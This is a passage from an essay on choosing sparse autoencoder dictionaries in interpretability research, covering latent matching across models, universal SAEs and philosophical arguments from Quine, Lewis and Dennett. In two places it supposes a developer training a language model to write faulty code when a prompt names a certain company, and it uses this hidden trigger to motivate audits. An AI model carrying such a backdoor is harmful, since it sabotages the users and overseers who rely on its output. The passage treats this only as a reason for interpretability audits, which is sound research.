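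Whether the overall arrangement converges is still unsettled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that ten neighbours among 15 million lie much closer to the starting image than ten among 1,024, so the larger test is also stricter. Koepke and colleagues' own results support this, since overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the data. *From Plato to Aristotle* also shows that correcting a best-of-all-layers score can remove a trend that is present at fixed layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that a raw score also mixes agreement about the scene with sensitivity to one caption's wording, and uses several captions per image to separate the two.

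None of this directly helps researchers choose a dictionary. Neighbour overlap depends only on the distances between inputs, so rotating one network's activations leaves the score unchanged. To compare dictionaries, researchers have to match the latents themselves.

### Matching latents after training

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through pairs of language models that split text into the same tokens. They matched each latent in one model's SAE with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most with its own. They dropped latent pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation and padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs that reused a latent from another pair. They then tested whether the remaining latents were arranged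 similarly in the two dictionaries, for example by correlating the distances between directions in one with the corresponding distances in the other.

In the middle layers, the matched pairs were significantly more alike than random pairings. Lan and colleagues conclude only that the latents in the two SAEs have a similar arrangement, not that they are the same latents. Filtering raised the scores considerably, so the result describes the latents that match well, not the dictionaries as a whole. Paulo and Belrose found that even two SAEs trained on the same model can differ widely, so matching latents after training can find only limited agreement.

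### Training one dictionary for several networks

The alternative is to train a single dictionary on all the networks together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all share one set of latents. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the code, and every decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activation from it.

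The shared latents included colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects, and the more universal ones tended to be more important. That correlation is suggestive, but the loss helps produce it. A code computed by SigLIP's encoder can't include a feature found only in DINOv2, so the loss favours latents that all three models can supply. The shared dictionary also contained concepts that SAEs trained on one model had missed. This could mean that other networks help reveal real features, or that a different loss yields a different dictionary.

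*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the method first aligns stretches of text that end at the same point in all four. In half of the training steps, the four models jointly determine which latents are active. In the other half, one model determines this for all four, so that the dictionary can also be used with a single model. The loss also penalizes errors in reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' codes.

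When latents were selected separately for each model, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE per model and 76.0% for the earlier kind of universal SAE. Inserting its reconstructions changed the models' predictions somewhat more than inserting those of the separate SAEs, with an average KL divergence of 0.330 against 0.274. Each model used 128 latents per stretch of text, and on average 59 of these were the same in all four models. The values of a typical latent had a correlation of about 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched after training.

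Agreement about what a latent does was weaker. Scores for how clearly a description identified a latent correlated at 0.93 between models, but scores for its link to input patterns correlated at only 0.52, and scores for its effect on the output at 0.48. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models use the shared latents partly in their own ways. The lower figures matter more to someone who wants a dictionary that describes computation.

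They also acknowledge that training directly rewards choosing the same latents and giving them similar values, which are two of their three tests of sharing. As a further test, they froze the dictionary and attached new models to it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. One was Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a different form of attention from the original four models. Its reconstructions from the frozen dictionary explained 97% as much variance as its own SAE did. This is good evidence that the new model's activations contain the information in the dictionary. But the new encoder learns to reproduce the original models' choices, so the result isn't evidence that an SAE trained on that model alone would have found the same latents.

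Three shared dictionaries trained from different seeds explained the same variance to within 0.003, but they may still have contained different latents. Four networks can agree closely on each shared dictionary even when the dictionaries differ from one another.

### Where agreement can come from

Agreement between two networks may not require either to have learned anything. Heap and colleagues suggested that random networks inherit a sparse code from the text. If so, two random networks given the same text would inherit the same code, and a shared dictionary could show excellent agreement on latents for single words. Lan and colleagues compared a trained model with a randomised copy, but training a shared dictionary on two randomised networks would test this more directly, because any agreement would have to come from the text or the method.

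The choice of networks can also raise agreement. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, trained a single SAE on a shared space built for five language models. They first screened candidate models by mapping each one's activations linearly to those of a Llama model and checking how often the right text could be picked out of 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored at most 5%. Screening is sensible for building a tool that works across compatible models, but agreement among the models that passed is weak evidence about networks in general. The rejected models are evidence that some pairs are hard to align, at least linearly.

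Networks that pass such tests also tend to have a lot in common. Most are transformers trained to predict human-written text, much of it from the web. If a notice about cookies appears on millions of pages, each model may have a latent for it. Wentworth could accept this, since the natural abstraction hypothesis concerns learners in the same environment. But the agreement is then evidence about the text, and several networks can represent the same pattern but use it differently. Their SAEs can also share a mistake. When L0 is too low, an SAE mixes features according to how they occur together, and these patterns will be similar for networks trained on similar text.

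Agreement between networks is more informative when they differ in something that might otherwise explain it. If a latent recurs in models with different architectures, the architecture is less likely to be the cause. Agreement between models trained on unrelated data would likewise make a quirk of the data a less likely cause, and agreement between an SAE and a quite different method would make the SAE a less likely cause. Qwen3.5 is a partial test of architecture, but the language-model experiments here provide much less evidence about the influence of the training data or the SAE.

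### Features that only one network has

A latent's absence from other networks is not evidence that it is wrong. Thasarathan and colleagues found that DINOv2 has features of its own, which is unsurprising because the three image models learned from different tasks. A description of DINOv2 that left out these features would be less accurate, however well the rest of it matched other networks.

A dictionary chosen for its agreement with other networks could omit an important latent. Suppose a developer trains a language model to write faulty code whenever a prompt mentions a certain company. Other models may represent the company's name, but there is no reason to expect them to represent an instruction to insert faults. A researcher looking for the cause of the faulty code needs the latent that has no counterpart in the other models.

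Minder and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The latents most specific to the chat model accounted for far more of the difference in the models' predictions than less specific latents did. Keeping only the latents the two models shared would have discarded much of the explanation for why they behave differently.

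## Is any criterion more than a preference?

No criterion so far has picked out a single dictionary in every setting. The choice of dictionary might therefore be arbitrary in any of several senses, each of which calls for a different remedy.

### What "arbitrary" can mean

Choosing between dictionaries is a preference in one sense when the criterion ranks them equally. This happens with the rotated dictionaries for an evenly covered circle, and listing the whole plane as a block removes the need to choose between them.

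A result can also depend on a setting that the researcher picks by convention. The choice is harmless if results convert exactly from one convention to another, as miles do to kilometres. But an SAE with k = 32 and one with k = 128 can contain different latents, and no formula converts one into the other. Researchers can address this by showing that a result holds over a range of settings, as the number of parts in the weight decomposition VPD did.

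A criterion can also be unrelated to what the network does. Principal component analysis normally gives one answer and has almost no settings, but its top direction in layer 10 of GPT-2 has very little effect on the predictions. Repeating the analysis or changing its settings would not reveal this, so researchers have to examine the weights or intervene on the network.

A criterion can be linked to what the network does and still fail to single out one decomposition. Output fidelity, for example, gives a perfect score to the raw neurons and to every rotation of them. Some of these ties may disappear as researchers learn more about the network. It is harder to say whether any would remain if they knew everything about it.

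### Quine's translators

Quine asked this question about translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example, in which a linguist is learning an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at things and asking "gavagai?" The speaker says yes to rabbits and no to owls.

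A second linguist translates the word as "undetached rabbit part" and predicts the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. The first linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the second linguist can translate "is the same as" as "is part of the same rabbit as", and the speaker's "yes" then fits both translations.

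The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* describes a general way to reinterpret a language. If we replace every object the language refers to with a different one and adjust every predicate to match, the two changes cancel out, and each sentence as a whole means what it did before. We can do the same to a dictionary, because an invertible matrix can change every direction and every code without changing the reconstruction.

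The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this problem is not special to translation, because evidence never fully determines a scientific theory either. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, since both translations would still fit even if we had settled on a complete theory of nature that fixed every physical fact about the speaker. He thought translation was indeterminate, meaning that there is no right answer, whereas a scientific theory is underdetermined, meaning that there may be a right answer that the evidence can't settle.

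### Which problem dictionaries have

Many disagreements between dictionaries are of the ordinary kind. In the first section's example, the activations couldn't show whether the combination (1,1) needed its own latent, but the next layer's weights could. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers can observe a network with perfect precision, repeat any experiment exactly and intervene at any point. Quine's linguist, by contrast, has only the speaker's responses. The evidence needed to settle these disagreements exists, although interpretability researchers often lack the time to examine all of it.

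Even a mechanism that is fully open to inspection has to be divided into units. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has a trivial explanation, the complete record of its calculations on an input. This record proves that the input leads to the output, but it is neither concise nor illuminating. Any dictionary groups the numbers in the record, but the record doesn't determine the grouping.

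Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) make a similar point with biology in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. A neuron's firing can be described as a single step in an account of the brain, or as the result of a lower-level mechanism in which ion channels open and close. They argue that both descriptions are mechanistic and that neither is more real.

Quine's argument is strongest for the network whose circuits read both a thousand animals and fifty attributes. Two researchers could agree on every weight, activation and possible intervention result, and still disagree about whether the layer "really" contains animals or attributes. No further discovery about the network could settle their disagreement. But there is an answer to whether the elephant circuit reads the elephant direction, and the researchers would already agree on it.

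It is unclear how many disagreements are like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Quine claimed a "trivial proof" only for the indeterminacy of what words refer to. He later called it a conjecture that whole sentences could have several correct translations that differ in overall meaning. One reason for doubt is that a translation has to preserve the links between sentences as well as their links to what people observe, and few translations may do both. A dictionary must meet similar demands if it has to fit the activations, the connections between layers and the effects of interventions. The lookup table in the XOR network fit all the activations but failed once the connection between the blocks was cut. It is easy to prove that rival dictionaries exist when reconstruction is the only test, but nobody has shown how many would pass every test in a language model.

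### Lewis and the exception for "short"

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world rules out many rival interpretations of a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view with Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to green things until some time t and to blue things afterwards. Everything we called green before t was also grue, so our past use of "green" fits both meanings. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. On his view, "green" therefore means green rather than grue, and "gavagai" means rabbit.

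Absorption produces latents that resemble "grue", such as "starts with S, except in 'short'". Sparsity favours a dictionary with that latent, while Lewis's criterion favours one with a plain "starts with S" latent. Lewis's criterion is right here, because interventions showed that Gemma uses the "starts with S" direction on "short".

But the evidence came from the interventions. If training had given Gemma a circuit that treated "short" as an exception, the more natural dictionary would have described Gemma wrongly. Natural properties of the world are a guide to a network only if training leads the network to use them. They also can't settle every choice between dictionaries, since when activations cover a circle evenly, no rotation of the dictionary is more natural than another.

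Naturalness is also hard to measure. A shorter definition doesn't show that "green" is more natural than "grue", because the length of a definition depends on the words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue until t and green afterwards. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" has the longer definition, "grue until t and bleen afterwards". The choice of coding language causes the same difficulty in the section on description length. Lewis avoids this difficulty by treating naturalness as a basic fact about the world, but this gives researchers no way to calculate naturalness.

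### Dennett and the coloured shapes

Daniel Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if describing the data with it takes fewer bits than listing the data item by item, which researchers can calculate. In his example, a program draws the same regular pattern six times, each in a frame of 900 dots, with between 1% and 50% of the dots wrong. By the entropy formula from the section on description length, specifying the wrong dots takes about 73 bits at 1% noise and 422 bits at 10%. At 50% it takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so using the pattern saves nothing.

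The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for coloured shapes both describe real patterns by Dennett's test, because either one needs only about five bits to describe an activation, while listing it number by number takes thousands. The test excludes many bad dictionaries, but it doesn't separate these two. Dennett would accept this result. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he thought that two interpretations of a system could tie for first place with no deeper fact to decide between them.

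*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) questions whether simple high-level models are compressed descriptions of a system's detailed behaviour, as Dennett supposed. A similar doubt applies to dictionaries, because an SAE's code doesn't fully describe the activations until you add the bits needed to specify its errors.

A further objection is that any dataset can be divided into pattern and noise in infinitely many ways. What counts as noise for one dictionary can be a pattern for another. For example, Leask and colleagues found a "make sure" latent that captured information a smaller SAE had left in its reconstruction error.

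Besides compression, Dennett considers whether a concept is useful. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity but, unlike a centre of gravity, it isn't useful in science. A direction halfway between "blue square" and "red circle" is just as easy to define and may also be useless.

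### Explanations already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that a network which handles new inputs well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations on learned representations, so researchers should try to extract that explanation instead of inventing one that happens to fit.

Their standard is explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the activations an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's own. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the right output. A dictionary trained only to minimise output divergence could be behaviourally faithful while changing the activations at every layer in between.

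Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to argue that such explanations exist and that researchers can find them. The original argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Similarly, a network's success on new inputs would be a miracle if its representations didn't correspond to anything in the world. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses the representations described in the explanation, it would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong.

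The no-miracles argument gives a good reason to take a successful explanation seriously, particularly when it predicts the results of new interventions. The argument is much weaker when the success is accurate reconstruction, because training selects dictionaries for low error. A low error can therefore be explained without assuming that the dictionary is correct. In *Sparse but Wrong*, SAEs achieved a lower error than the correct dictionary by mixing features.

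The argument also doesn't establish Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network's explanation is unique, because rival explanations can succeed equally well. The animals and the attributes both rebuild every activation exactly, so both are perfectly faithful by the written definition. The lookup table for the XOR network also meets that definition, and only an intervention reveals that it doesn't match the network's causal structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi elsewhere require an explanation to match this structure, which rules out the lookup table but doesn't decide between animals and attributes, because the network uses both.

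They also accept that the best explanation depends partly on the researcher. Anyone who trains an SAE has already assumed that features are sparse and linear, and how precise an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing its behaviour requires a much more precise one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, compares explanations by their virtues, which include accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify different phenomena. These virtues can favour different dictionaries. A dictionary of fifty attributes is smaller than one of a thousand animals, and it unifies more, since its size direction also applies to houses. But the animal dictionary gives a simpler account of each input and of the circuit that stores facts about elephants. Listing the virtues makes the reasons for a choice explicit,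 but someone still has to decide how much each virtue counts.

### Doubts about a complete list

Even if a network contains its own explanation, a dictionary may be the wrong form for it. The weak version of the feature hypothesis is that networks represent many features as directions, and there is now a lot of evidence for this. The strong version is that networks represent everything they compute with as directions, and that people can understand each direction separately. If the strong version is true, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole network.

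Critics doubt both parts of the strong version. A network might need a counter for how many times it has repeated a step. The counter could have its own direction and still make no sense to someone who looked only at the texts that activate it, because its meaning comes from its role in the procedure. Other knowledge may have no direction at all. A chess program can choose a move because a long search found better positions after it, without representing that reason anywhere. A network could similarly use many small circuits to follow the rule for how knights move, without representing the rule itself.

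These arguments are about what is possible, and they don't measure how much a language model computes in this way. They undermine any claim that the best dictionary is a complete description, but they don't show that existing latents are wrong, and they matter less to someone looking for one particular feature. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can accept them because their view doesn't require features to be directions.

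*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether latents are the parts from which a model builds word meanings. Holism is the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together. SAEs suggest an alternative, in which "king" is a sum of parts such as "royal", "masculine" and "leader".

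Grindrod replies that accurate reconstruction from a set of parts doesn't show that they are parts of the meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. You could recombine them to rebuild many words, but no column would be part of a word's meaning.

Latents often don't look like parts of meanings. When Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*, four latents contributed noticeably. One responded to forms of "grow" and seemed to account for most of the meaning. Another responded to words ending in "-ing". Grindrod concludes that latents belong alongside words in one network of similar and dissimilar meanings, not at a more basic level.

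This is a good objection to treating latents as the atoms of meaning, but a latent that isn't an atom of meaning can still be a unit of computation. For example, a circuit may well use an "-ing" direction to predict the next word. Holism also gives little help with choosing a dictionary. On Grindrod's view, two spaces represent the same meanings if each word has the same neighbours in both. Rotating the activations preserves every word's neighbours, so the choice of axes makes no difference to meaning, though it can still matter to a circuit that uses a particular direction.

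### Letting the task decide

Quine thought translation was possible despite its indeterminacy. Translators choose "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier. Williams and colleagues recommend a similar attitude to neural networks, arguing that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, not by whether it mirrors the network's one true structure. Different purposes may then call for different decompositions.

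Tests of usefulness in 2025 were discouraging for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built from SAE latents with standard classifiers on 113 datasets. They included conditions where they expected SAEs to help, such as scarce examples, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

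Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result the same year. Linear probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then made SAE research a lower priority, though Google researchers still trained a large new collection of SAEs for *Gemma Scope 2*.

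These studies compare using a dictionary with not using one. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, while an SAE can find concepts nobody was looking for. The results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but much weaker evidence against using them for discovery.

Comparisons show that the best dictionary depends on the task. The best dictionary size varied across Leask and colleagues' classification datasets. Among Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, the one with a frozen decoder was slightly better at classification than the one with a soft-frozen decoder, but much worse at editing facts. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, transcoder latents beat single neurons at detecting word pairs but not at other classification tasks.

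This is a defect if a researcher claims that a dictionary contains the network's own units, because those can't change when the task changes from classification to editing, but it isn't a problem if the researcher offers the dictionary as a tool. Quine wavered over whether to call both of two equally good theories of the world true, or only one. Researchers can accept both dictionaries with little harm if they state what each one describes. The animal dictionary describes what the circuits that store facts about animals read, and the attribute dictionary describes what the allergy circuit reads. These statements are compatible, and researchers can test both.

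Usefulness can still be an arbitrary criterion, because a latent can be useful without being linked to what the network does. In the network whose next layer ignores the second coordinate, a latent for v would perfectly classify a property that has no effect on the output. Editing and steering are better tests because they succeed only if the change affects what the network does, although a direction close to the right one can also pass them.

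Researchers also can't choose a dictionary by its usefulness for a task when they don't know what the task will be. A researcher who suspects that a developer has trained a model to write faulty code can compare dictionaries by how well they reveal faulty code, but one who has to check a model for any hidden behaviour has no such test and must choose a dictionary before knowing which latents will matter.
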